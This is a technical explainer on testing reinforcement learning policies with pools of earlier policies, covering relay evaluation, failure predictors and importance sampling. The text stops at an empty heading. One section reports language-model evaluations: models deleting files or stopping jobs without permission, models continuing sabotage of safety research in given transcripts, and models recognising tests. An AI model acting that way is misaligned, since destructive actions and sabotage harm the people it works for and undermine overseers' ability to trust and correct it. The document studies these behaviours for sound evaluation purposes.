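# Testing new reinforcement learning policies with the policies trained before them

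## Why trained policies differ and how the differences can be used for testing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next, usually in the form of a neural network. Most teams train several, because they try different settings, repeat runs that went badly and save copies along the way. By the time a policy is ready for serious testing, a team may have dozens of older policies for the same task. These older policies behave differently and fail in different situations, which makes them useful for testing the new one. A situation in which several of them failed is more likely to reveal a weakness in the new policy than one picked at random.

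### The basic terms

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained policies to keep a simulated human body on its feet. The body has 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move). At each step, the policy receives 67 numbers describing the state of the joints and chooses how the body moves them. The reward grows with the height of the head. An episode is one run from a starting pose. It lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early, with a large penalty, if the head drops below 0.7 metres.

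Training uses random numbers at many points, for example to set the network's initial weights and to pick exploratory actions. The seed determines these numbers, so training with a different seed gives a different policy. A checkpoint is a copy of a policy saved during training. The policy under test is the new one, whose weaknesses the tester wants to find.

For the humanoid, a test case is a starting pose. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) define a test case more exactly as a simulator state and a key that fixes every random event after that state. They also make each policy always take its most likely action, so that the same policy on the same case always gives the same result. The oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passes or fails. For the humanoid, it checks whether the head ever dropped below 0.7 metres. In the small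 Atari-style games that Betten and colleagues used, a run fails if it ends within ten steps of the starting state.

Testers cannot always fix the randomness. With a physical robot, they can choose the starting pose but not whether a foot slips, so a test case has a probability of failure instead of a fixed verdict. Uesato and colleagues treat failure as probabilistic in this way.

The pool is the set of previously trained policies that the tester uses to make, select or weight test cases. Keeping a few policies out of the pool lets the tester check whether the finished cases are also hard for policies that had no part in making them.

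### Why random testing is slow

The obvious way to test the humanoid is random testing: run it from poses drawn from the ordinary distribution and count the falls. This works well when falls are common. Suppose, though, that the policy must fall in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, and the tester wants to be 95% sure of it. If the true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester needs n large enough that a policy exactly at the limit would produce a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

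(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

With p = 1/10,000, that comes to 29,956 episodes, or about 30,000, all without a fall. If the policy falls once, reaching the same confidence takes about 47,000 episodes in total. Even a policy that falls half as often as allowed, once in 20,000 episodes, has a 78% chance of falling at least once in the 30,000 and so failing the test.

(In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues derive the same approximation but then put the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes above 50%. By their own formula it is e^−2, about 14%.)

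Among their five trained humanoid agents, the median fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would therefore need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the roughly 275,000 used in training. The expected wait for a first fall was 77 hours of simulation. Random testing also could not identify the most reliable of 50 checkpoints, because 36 of them had not fallen by the end of the evaluation.

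Choosing hard cases finds a policy's failures sooner, but the share of those cases it fails is not its failure rate in ordinary use and should not be reported as such.

### Where the differences come from

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured sources of variation in training separately. They used deep Q-learning, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. When they controlled every random draw, five training runs on the Atari game Breakout gave exactly the same scores. They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each, and measured the standard deviation of the final scores as a percentage of the mean. It was 44% when only the initial weights differed, 17% when only the exploratory actions differed, 12% when only rounding on the graphics processor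 differed, and 7% when only the sampling of stored experience differed.

One explanation for why trained policies differ is that a tiny difference in the weights eventually changes one action, the changed action leads to different experience, and training on that experience pushes the weights further apart. Supervised learning on a fixed dataset lacks this feedback loop because the model's behaviour does not affect what data it sees next.

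Five runs per group are too few to rank the sources of randomness, and the ranking may not matter much. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, started pairs of runs with the same initial weights and the same first experience but let all other randomness differ. Across five simulated control tasks, the scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. Outside reinforcement learning, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent produced nearly as much variability as all other sources combined. Someone building a pool of policies can change the seed without choosing which random draw to vary.

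Some of those seeds will give useless policies. When Bjorck and colleagues trained on a walking task with 40 seeds, several runs never learned to walk, while the other runs had fairly similar scores. The failed runs didn't learn because the network's outputs grew so large that the learning signal vanished. Fixing this and a related problem reduced the standard deviation over 21 tasks by a factor of more than three. How much a pool varies therefore depends on the training algorithm, and when the algorithm is unstable, part of the variation comes from failed runs.

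Policies also differ because of hyperparameters, the settings that the designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. However, differences caused by the random seed can easily be mistaken for effects of the hyperparameters. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) describes two groups of five runs on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. All the runs had identical settings and differed only in their seeds, yet the average learning curves of the two groups did not fall within the same distribution.

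Policies also differ by stage of training, and not only because early ones are worse. The 50 humanoid checkpoints in Uesato and colleagues did not become steadily more reliable, and the last one was not a safe choice. Nagarajan and colleagues found that, within a single training run, scores on individual starting states changed sharply between evaluations, while the average over 100 starting states was steadier. Two neighbouring checkpoints with similar averages can therefore pass and fail different cases.

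### The seed alone can change behaviour

Differences in score are of limited use to a tester, who needs policies that behave differently. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives the most detailed evidence that changing the random seed is enough to produce such policies. It follows up an earlier experiment in Procgen Maze, a game that generates a new maze for each level. In that experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it was then placed in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, it generally went to the gem.

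Ramanauskas and Şimşek shrank the maze to 5 × 5 squares without dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, changing only the seed, and ran every agent on the same 1,000 new levels with two objects each. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent takes about 4 steps on average, and a random one takes 96. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching one object first in 80% of levels as a full preference.

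When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went for the gem, but several showed no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green instead, many agents went for the line and others for the gem. The proposed explanation is that the agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Because yellow is red plus green, an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and which one it ends up using varies with the seed. In 100 further runs with black backgrounds, the agents divided roughly evenly between a red line and a green line.

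The explanation does not account for all the results. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line, which shows up in only one channel, so by this explanation they should all have behaved alike. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, they also split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say why.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A pool of 15 policies would have about a 3% chance of containing an agent like that, so a small pool will show common differences but will usually miss one this rare.

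In this study, the seed determined both the initial weights and the training levels, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The game is also a toy environment, and the agents did not encounter two-object levels in training.

No direct replication seems to have appeared since, but later work supports the broader finding that policies with similar scores can behave differently. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the difference between two independent runs of the same algorithm by averaging how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are across the states that the algorithm's policies tend to visit. On 18 control tasks, a change to the training reduced this divergence by up to a factor of 100, but reduced the variance of the total reward by only about half. A team that adopts this method should get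 more predictable policies but a less useful pool for testing. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of behavioural dependence, so even the sign of the effect changed with the seed. Three runs are very few, but they show that relying on a single run is risky.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found a clearer case of the same pattern outside reinforcement learning. Initial weights and data order had no effect on accuracy for familiar data, but either could change accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than 90% in the extreme case.

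Some evidence suggests that trained policies can differ very little. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports that the random seed has a small effect on agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded experience. The average variances correspond to a standard deviation of roughly five to seven percentage points in success rate. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) presents policies that differ internally but visit the same states and take the same actions. Adding a second such policy to a pool takes computing time but adds no new behaviour.

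Noise can also look like a difference between policies. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that learned from human demonstrations, the experimenters ran the same checkpoint twice on the same ten object placements, for twelve pairs of trials. The outcome changed on 40 of the 120 placements, close to the 44 expected if every attempt were an independent draw at the pair's average success rate. If two different policies had produced these results, a careless tester would have concluded that they fail on different placements. Fixing the random key removes this problem where the simulator allows it. Otherwise, each policy needs several runs per case.

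### Four uses of a pool

A pool can serve a tester in four ways, and they call for different policies.

| Use | What the pool supplies | Kind of pool | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of starting states | Situations that other policies reached, from which the new policy starts | A mixture: varied enough to reach unusual states, competent enough that the states are not already lost | Recorded runs of each pool policy, then one run of the new policy per state |
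| Source of failure data | Records of which starting conditions led to failure | Weaker checkpoints, which fail often | Little if the training run logged conditions and outcomes; otherwise new runs of each checkpoint |
| Opponents or partners | The other players in a shared task | Varied styles | Every episode runs several policies, and each addition to the pool brings new pairings |
| Judges of difficulty | A pass or fail from each pool policy on each candidate case | Strong, distinct peers | One run per pool policy per candidate, so cost rises in proportion to the size of the pool |

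Uesato and colleagues already used a simple form of borrowed starting states in the humanoid experiment. They took the starting poses from 100,000 runs of a separately trained agent. To make sure the poses were feasible, they discarded the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall, which left 60 million poses.

Weak policies are needed to collect failure data because strong ones fail too rarely. A checkpoint that falls once in 100 episodes yields a hundred times as many failures as one that falls once in 10,000. This provides enough examples to train a failure predictor, a model that estimates from the starting conditions how likely a policy is to fail. But the same weak checkpoint shouldn't be used to measure how difficult a case is, because it fails many cases that any decent policy passes. Counting its results would make easy cases look hard.

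Betten and colleagues therefore used only strong policies as judges. They trained more than 100 policies per game, for 200 million steps each, and even these varied widely in some games, with average scores from 350 to 750 in Breakout. They ranked candidate cases by a difficulty score, the share of judges that fail a case, and required that at least one judge pass it. With 15 judges, sorting 20,000 candidates takes 300,000 runs, though each run can stop after ten steps. Training the pool takes far more computation. A team that has already searched over hyperparameters and seeds has done most of this training, but a team with a single policy would have to train the whole pool, and should compare the computation needed with that of running more random tests.

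All four uses assume that policies trained for the same task fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues state this assumption for earlier checkpoints and give an idealised version in which the chance of failure is the difficulty of the case multiplied by the fragility of the policy. If that held exactly, every policy would rank the cases in the same order, and a single old policy that failed often enough could replace the whole pool. But policies can also fail on different cases, as the maze agents do. If the designer meant the agent to seek lines, an agent that relies on the red channel fails a level with a green line and a yellow gem, while an agent that relies on the green channel passes. A useful pool has enough shared weakness that one policy's failures help predict another's, and enough difference that each policy adds information. Testers have to measure how much the failures in a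 particular pool overlap on the task in question.

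## Starting the new policy in states that other policies reached

A tester can stop an old policy partway through a successful run and let the new policy take over. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, called this relay evaluation and tried it on simulated walking robots. Policies that rarely fell when they ran alone fell in a large share of the runs they took over, and policies trained with some algorithms fell in most of them.

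### The procedure

The test needs a simulator that can save its state and load it again.

1. Run a pool policy from an ordinary start and save the complete simulator state at a few points along the way.
2. Check that the pool policy itself succeeds from each saved state, and discard the states where it doesn't.
3. Load a saved state, give control to the policy under test and run it for a fixed number of steps.
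4. Apply the oracle, repeat with states from other pool policies, and compute the failure rate.
5. Run the policy under test from ordinary starts for the same number of steps and compare the two rates.

After step 2, every remaining state is known to be solvable, because the policy that reached it also passed the test from there. Without this check, a failure by the new policy might only mean that the robot was already falling when the test began.

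A useful control is to resume the policy under test from its own saved states. If it often fails there too, the likely cause is an error in saving or loading. A policy with memory also relies on earlier observations, so the tester has to feed it the history of the run. Otherwise it will start with an empty memory, which it would never have in the middle of a real episode.

### Relay evaluation on simulated robots

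Lan and colleagues used four simulated robots: Humanoid (a human figure), Walker2d (a pair of legs), Hopper (a single leg) and Ant (a body on four legs). An ordinary run lasts up to 1,000 steps and always begins from nearly the same pose. The researchers left out a fifth robot, HalfCheetah, because its simulation continues after a fall, so it has no standard rule for failure.

For each robot, they trained ten policies with each of four algorithms, 160 policies in total. Three are in common use: Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for varying its actions; TD3, a related method without that reward; and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The fourth was a version of PPO that trains policies to withstand small errors in what they observe, SA-PPO on Humanoid and ATLA-PPO on the other robots.

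Every policy both supplied states and was tested. To supply states, each policy made 200 runs. Lan and colleagues kept the 100 runs with the highest total reward and took five states from each, all at least 500 steps before the run ended. A policy under test passed if it continued from a state for 500 steps without the simulator ending the run. The average failure rates on Humanoid were as follows.

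| Policies that supplied the states | Their own failure rate from those states | SAC under test | TD3 under test | PPO under test | SA-PPO under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 65.1% |
| TD3 | 0.6% | 33.6% | 60.5% | 78.4% | 67.5% |
| PPO | 3.9% | 48.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% | 63.2% |
| SA-PPO | 0.1% | 83.8% | 96.2% | 92.9% | 77.0% |

The ten SAC policies failed 0.9% of the time from their own saved states and 38.0% of the time from each other's, although they differed only in their seeds. For PPO, the rates were 3.9% and 81.6%. (The paper's abstract describes the 3.9% as the failure rate in regular testing, but in the results it is the rate from the policies' own saved states.)

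A policy's failure rate from its own saved states is a misleadingly low baseline, because the filter kept only the better half of its runs. Its failure rate from ordinary starts is a fairer one. SAC policies failed from ordinary starts 0.6% of the time on Humanoid, 0.2% on Walker2d and 5.8% on Hopper. The choice of baseline matters most on Hopper, where SAC policies failed 32.6% of the time from each other's states. That is 88 times their rate from their own filtered states, but less than six times their rate from ordinary starts.

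Relay failure rates ranged from 14.5% to 88.9% on Walker2d and from 19.8% to 70.2% on Hopper, depending on the two algorithms involved. On Ant, they stayed between 2.3% and 10.0%, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to tip over. The test is therefore much less useful for some tasks than for others.

The test needs few runs when relay failures are common. A policy that fails 38% of relay runs has a 99% chance of failing at least once in ten independent relay runs, compared with about 6% in ten ordinary runs if it fails 0.6% of those.

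However, individual policies differed widely from these averages. The 38.0% for SAC has a reported spread of 33.9 percentage points, so some SAC policies coped with most of the states and others with very few. The table also isn't a fair ranking of the algorithms, since the SAC and TD3 policies trained for three million steps and the PPO policies for one million.

### Why the policies fail after a takeover

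Lan and colleagues saw that each SAC policy kept its balance by holding the upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from policy to policy. A policy that takes over has to move the body from the other policy's posture into its own without falling. If it manages this, it does about as well as the policy it replaced. On the states from other SAC policies that it survived, the average SAC policy earned a reward of 2,733 over the next 500 steps, compared with 2,743 for the policies it replaced.

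They also plotted states from six Humanoid policies, two from each of the three common algorithms, on a two-dimensional map. The six sets of states barely overlapped, even for policies trained with the same algorithm. Such maps distort distances, so the plot doesn't show how far apart the sets are.

The SAC policies seem to have learned to balance, but only over a range of postures too narrow to include many of those that other policies use. Lan and colleagues go further and suggest that the policies may have memorised actions for a limited number of states instead of learning to balance in general. However, the SAC policies survived 62% of the states they took over from other SAC policies, which would be hard to explain if they had only memorised their own runs.

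SAC also trains a second network, which estimates the future reward of an action in a given state. These estimates partly predicted failure. On Humanoid, they averaged 590 in a policy's own states. In states from other SAC policies, they averaged 305 where the policy survived and 103 where it fell. A tester with access to this network could try the lowest-rated states first. On Hopper, the corresponding averages were 363, 355 and 337, so sorting states by these estimates would help much less.

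### Choosing the handover point and the pool

A state saved very early in a run is an easy test because it looks much like an ordinary start, whichever policy produced it. This is one reason to discard the opening of each run, as Uesato and colleagues did. If a state is saved very late, too little of the original run remains to show that the robot could have kept going. Between these limits, it is better to take a few states from many runs than many states from a few runs, because neighbouring states in one run are nearly the same test.

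The runs after the handover can often be short. Lan and colleagues found that failures usually came soon after the new policy took over. Short runs are enough to catch falls, but catching a policy that slowly drifts off course would take longer runs.

The SAC results show that using the same algorithm for the pool and the policy under test does not make the test easy. SAC policies did slightly better on states from TD3 policies than on states from other SAC policies. Adding another algorithm to the pool can still make a large difference. On Humanoid, the SA-PPO states were the hardest for all four kinds of policy, although SA-PPO policies almost never fell from them. On Walker2d, the PPO states were the easiest. A tester cannot know in advance which algorithm will produce the hard states, so a pool with several algorithms is safer.

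The most useful evidence on how many policies to include comes from a training experiment by Lan and colleagues. They trained new SAC policies on Humanoid, starting about 90% of the training runs in states that other SAC policies had reached, and then gave the new policies the relay test. With states from one other policy, the failure rate on SAC states rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the new policy adapted too closely to that one source. The rate fell to 41.5% with two sources, 24.0% with four and 11.4% with eight, and was 13.2% with sixteen.

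Lan and colleagues think the improvement stopped because Humanoid allows too many styles of movement for even sixteen policies to cover. Another possible explanation is that eight policies already covered most of the styles that SAC tends to produce. The results on states from SA-PPO fit this second explanation, because the new policies still failed from about 60% of those states with eight source policies and 58% with sixteen. If the second explanation is right, a tester who already has about eight policies from one algorithm would gain more by adding policies from a different algorithm than by training the same one with more seeds. However, this applies a result about training to testing, and the evidence comes from only one robot.

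### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

Training sixteen extra policies to supply starting states requires about seventeen times as much training. Lan and colleagues therefore developed Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), in which a policy restarts from states that it reached earlier in training. The policy's movements change as it learns, so these earlier states can replace those from other policies.

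STA starts about 90% of training runs from a previously visited state. The algorithm stores a state if the reward over the following 50 steps was in the top 75% for the latest round of training. As the policy improves, a rising threshold excludes old states whose reward is now too low. To choose a starting state, the algorithm draws five candidates at random and picks the one with the lowest expected future reward under the current policy. It then runs the policy from there for 100 steps.

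The results below are for states supplied by ordinary SAC policies.

| Robot | Ordinary SAC training | Training with states from 16 other policies | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

On the difficult SA-PPO states in Humanoid, STA reduced the failure rate from 83.8% to 25.2%. This also shows that policies that did not produce those states can survive most of them. STA did not hurt performance from ordinary starts. On Humanoid, the average reward rose from 5,650 to 5,899 and the failure rate fell from 0.6% to 0.5%.

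Much of the benefit on Humanoid came from choosing unfamiliar states. When the algorithm started from a random old state instead of the least promising of five, the failure rate on SAC states was 19.7%. Keeping all past experience to learn from, without restarting from old states, hardly helped on Humanoid, where the rate was 34.1%, and on Walker2d the rate rose to 41.3%.

The figures for Walker2d and Hopper are probably somewhat too favourable. Lan and colleagues used a different threshold for excluding old states on these two robots than on Humanoid, and the threshold comparison they report uses the relay test itself. With the Humanoid threshold, the failure rate on SAC states was 9.6% on Walker2d and 14.1% on Hopper. STA still reduces failures at that threshold, but no longer by a factor of three on Hopper.

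A tester should find out how a policy was trained before interpreting its relay results. If training started the policy in states from the pool, the test has to use states from held-out policies.

### Human starts and edited states

Researchers borrowed starting states before relay evaluation existed. By 2015, they were starting some evaluations of Atari agents from positions that a human player had reached. These human starts kept an agent from scoring well by repeating one memorised sequence of moves. Agent starts are states that another trained agent reached, such as the poses that Uesato and colleagues used.

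A related approach creates the starting states by hand. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Atari games so that a tester can save the state of a game at any point, edit it and restart from there. The usual Atari emulator provides an image or raw memory, which makes it hard to remove a brick or change the direction of a ball.

Foley and colleagues used this to test two PPO agents on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to clear a wall of bricks. One agent had trained for 10 million steps and scored 407 points on average, and the other had trained for 50 million and scored 777. They ran each agent 30 times per condition, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

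The first experiment left only one brick standing and varied its position. The median time to hit it ranged from 20 to 400 steps, with no obvious pattern across the wall. The second experiment varied the ball's starting angle. Both agents handled most angles well, but the better-trained one had trouble with vertical launches, sometimes bouncing the ball straight up and down without making progress. Neither agent scored when the ball started horizontally, because the ball then bounces from side to side forever and no policy could succeed.

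The last experiment tested researchers' speculation that good Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and clears many bricks quickly. Foley and colleagues built tunnels that lacked only one brick and checked whether the agents would finish them. The agents kept hitting the ball to their usual places wherever the tunnel was. The less-trained agent favoured the right side and the other the centre column.

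Editing a state makes a failure easier to explain because the tester changes one thing at a time, whereas states that another policy reached usually differ from the familiar ones in many ways at once. However, there is no guarantee that success is possible from an edited state, as the horizontal ball shows, so the tester has to establish this separately.

### Whether such states occur in real use

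A policy that always starts from the same pose and runs undisturbed may never enter another policy's posture. In that case, its failures in a relay test would not occur in use. Foley and colleagues accept a version of this argument, writing that it is reasonable to fit an agent closely to its training environment if it will only ever run there. But they think broader tests are necessary when someone claims the agent has learned something general.

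Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that takes over mid-drive from a human or from another system with different priorities. It has no control over the car's speed or position when it takes over. The same thing happens when an operator replaces a running machine's software, since the new policy starts in whatever state the old one left.

The argument is strong for takeovers, provided the pool resembles whoever will hand over control. If human drivers will hand over control, recordings of human driving provide better starting states than runs by other policies. The argument is weaker for disturbances, because a push or a slip can move a robot out of its usual states but does not usually put it into another policy's posture. Robustness to one kind of departure from the usual states is also evidently a poor guide to robustness to another. SA-PPO policies had trained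 to withstand small errors in their observations, yet they failed from 77.0% of the Humanoid states reached by other SA-PPO policies. Pushing a robot is therefore a better test of how it copes with pushes than starting it in other policies' states.

Even where takeovers occur, the relay failure rate measures only how often the policy fails after one. If takeovers happen in 1 of 1,000 episodes and the policy fails after 38% of them, they add about 0.04 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be.

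### Resuming a language model from earlier transcripts

A language model is also a policy, because it maps the text so far to what it writes next. The tester hands over control by cutting off a transcript from an earlier model and letting the new model continue it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested models this way, but they cut the transcripts at different places.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on ChatGPT conversations that users had with an earlier one. OpenAI picks user messages at random from these conversations, deletes everything after each message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI uses the share of replies with a given problem as its forecast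 of how often that problem will occur after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

Because the sample is random, the method estimates ordinary failure rates and does not concentrate on hard cases. It therefore shares the main weakness of random testing, which can miss rare failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

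The forecasts were good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared them with a set of prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the selected prompts 7 times. Prompts that made earlier models misbehave can therefore be a poor guide to how often a new model will misbehave in normal use.

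The forecasts did less well against the simple assumption that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, they were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

To measure how much it matters that the conversations came from another model, they also had GPT-5.4 resume conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun and, separately, conversations that it had begun itself. The largest forecasting errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. On Humanoid, by contrast, SAC policies failed about 40 times as often from each other's states as from their own. One possible reason for the difference is that users write much of a conversation, so its state depends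 less on the model. Successive models from one company may also resemble each other more than robot policies trained with different seeds do.

Restoring the state is difficult when the model uses tools, because the state then includes files, programs and online services. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulating model the original transcript, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. Another model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had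 none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that concentrates on hard cases. Anthropic searched internal coding sessions for moments when a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping running jobs. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action and let Claude Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 choose the next action. The transcripts came from sessions with Opus 4.6 and several versions of Mythos Preview.

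Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets of transcripts, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model the transcripts came from. Every transcript had led to a destructive action when it was first recorded, yet both models acted destructively less than half the time, so each transcript needs several attempts.

Starting from the recorded failures of a fixed pool of models also favours models that fail in other situations. Discussing a broader audit that also continued such sessions, Anthropic notes that a new model could look safer while being just as reckless in different situations. It expected any such bias to slightly favour Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had supplied none of the transcripts.

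The system card also reports an outside group's test, which gave models transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine safety research in small ways. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports the same figures for the later Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and adds 0% for a preview of Opus 4.7. The transcripts came from a process designed to generate realistic sabotage, not from earlier models' ordinary work.

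Here too, the starting states may never occur, because a model would first have to begin the sabotage itself. The system card notes this and says that the test does not directly measure behaviour in use. It still describes the result as useful, because it matters whether a model that finds sabotage in its own transcript will report and repair it or carry on.

A language model may also notice that it did not write the earlier steps and behave differently as a result. UK AISI calls this ability "prefill awareness" and measures it separately. Williams and colleagues checked a related ability, whether a model can tell that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. But GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself, so the result does not show whether it would recognise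 another model's replies.

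## Predicting failures from a policy's earlier checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues used failures recorded from earlier checkpoints during training to predict where a trained policy would fail. On the simulated humanoid, they needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing.

### Training the predictor and searching with it

1. During training, log the starting condition of each episode, the stage of training and whether the episode ended in failure. If the training algorithm adds random noise to the actions so that the policy explores, log the amount of noise as well.
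2. Train a failure predictor on this log. It takes the starting condition, the training stage and the noise, and estimates the probability of failure.
3. Draw a large set of starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and run the policy under test from the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. If the policy passes, draw a new set and repeat.

Scoring a condition takes far less time than running an episode, so the tester can score many conditions for each one they run. Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 conditions at a time in a driving simulator and 10,000 on the humanoid. Drawing ten times as many roughly halved the number of episodes needed to find a failure, and drawing a tenth as many more than quadrupled it.

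Drawing a new set each time spreads the test over different conditions, which helps because the predictor can be badly wrong about its top choice. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would run the single worst condition repeatedly.

The log should leave out the start of training, when the policy fails under almost all conditions, so its failures give little information about which conditions are hard. Uesato and colleagues used the last 150,000 of about 270,000 episodes for the driving task and the last 200,000 of about 275,000 for the humanoid task.

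The driving predictor was a small neural network. Because the humanoid fell so rarely, its predictor was instead a model that compares a new condition with the 32 most similar ones in the log. When nothing in the log is similar, this model gives a higher probability of failure, which steers the search towards unfamiliar conditions.

### Why the shape of the predictor matters more than its level

In the idealised case from the first section, the chance of failure is the difficulty of the condition multiplied by the fragility of the policy:

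f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

Here x is the starting condition and θ describes the policy, for example by its stage of training. The weak checkpoints in the log fail often, so they provide plenty of evidence about g.

The log contains much less information about h for the policy under test, because that policy rarely fails. But an error in h does little harm. If the predictor's h is ten times too high, every prediction for this policy is ten times too high, but the conditions stay in the same order and the search picks the same ones. An error in g is more serious because it puts the wrong conditions at the top of the ranking.

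Real policies don't follow this formula exactly. A policy might fail on sharp turns early in training and on something else later, in which case the difficulty of a condition depends on the training stage. The predictor receives both the condition and the stage as inputs and can learn such changes, but only if the log contains enough failures of each kind.

### Estimating the failure rate

The search described above does not give a failure rate. To estimate one, the tester uses importance sampling, which means choosing conditions at random but making dangerous ones more likely by a known amount, then correcting the estimate for this.

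The tester draws a condition x from the ordinary distribution and accepts it with probability f(x)^α, where f is the predictor and α is a number that the tester sets. If the tester rejects the condition, they draw another. They run the policy once from each accepted condition, until they have run T episodes. Each failure counts 1/f(x)^α, since a condition that was twice as likely to enter the test should count half as much. The estimate is

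failure rate ≈ Z × (sum of 1/f(x)^α over all failures) / T

The normalising constant Z is the average of f(x)^α over the ordinary distribution. The tester can compute it from many fresh draws without running any episodes.

The estimate is correct on average for any predictor that never gives zero where failure is possible. The predictor and α only affect how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. To find the best α, let p(x) be the ordinary density of conditions, q(x) the density in the test, and f\*(x) the true chance of failure. A failure at x then has weight p(x)/q(x), and the variance is smallest when the average squared weight,

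∫ p(x)² f\*(x) / q(x) dx,

is smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never less than (∫ p(x) √f\*(x) dx)², and it reaches that minimum when q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f\*(x). With a correct predictor, the best choice is therefore α = 1/2.

A condition that fails 4% of the time should therefore enter the test twice as often as one that fails 1% of the time. With α = 1, it would enter four times as often, and conditions with a low chance of failure would enter so rarely that a single failure there would have a huge weight. Uesato and colleagues leave α adjustable because another value may work better when the predictor is wrong.

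Suppose that 1% of starting conditions are hazardous, and that the policy fails from these 1% of the time and never fails from the rest, so its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The predictor wrongly estimates the failure probability as 0.04 for hazardous conditions and 0.0001 for the others. With α = 1/2, the calculation is as follows.

- The tester accepts a hazardous condition with probability √0.04 = 0.2 and any other with probability √0.0001 = 0.01.
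- Z is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0020 + 0.0099 = 0.0119.
- The share of accepted episodes that are hazardous is 0.0020 / 0.0119, or about 17%, compared with 1% in ordinary use.
- The policy fails in 1% of those, or about once in 595 accepted episodes. Failures therefore appear about 17 times as often as in random testing.
- Each failure counts 1/0.2 = 5, so the estimate averages 0.0119 × 5 / 595, which is 1 in 10,000.

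The tester also needs only about a seventeenth as many episodes as random testing for an equally precise estimate.

The same example shows why the scale of the predictions doesn't matter here either. If both predictions were four times smaller, at 0.01 and 0.000025, the acceptance probabilities and Z would halve, the weight of each failure would double, and the estimate would stay the same. The tester would have to draw twice as many conditions per episode, but drawing them takes almost no time.

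### Results in driving and on the humanoid

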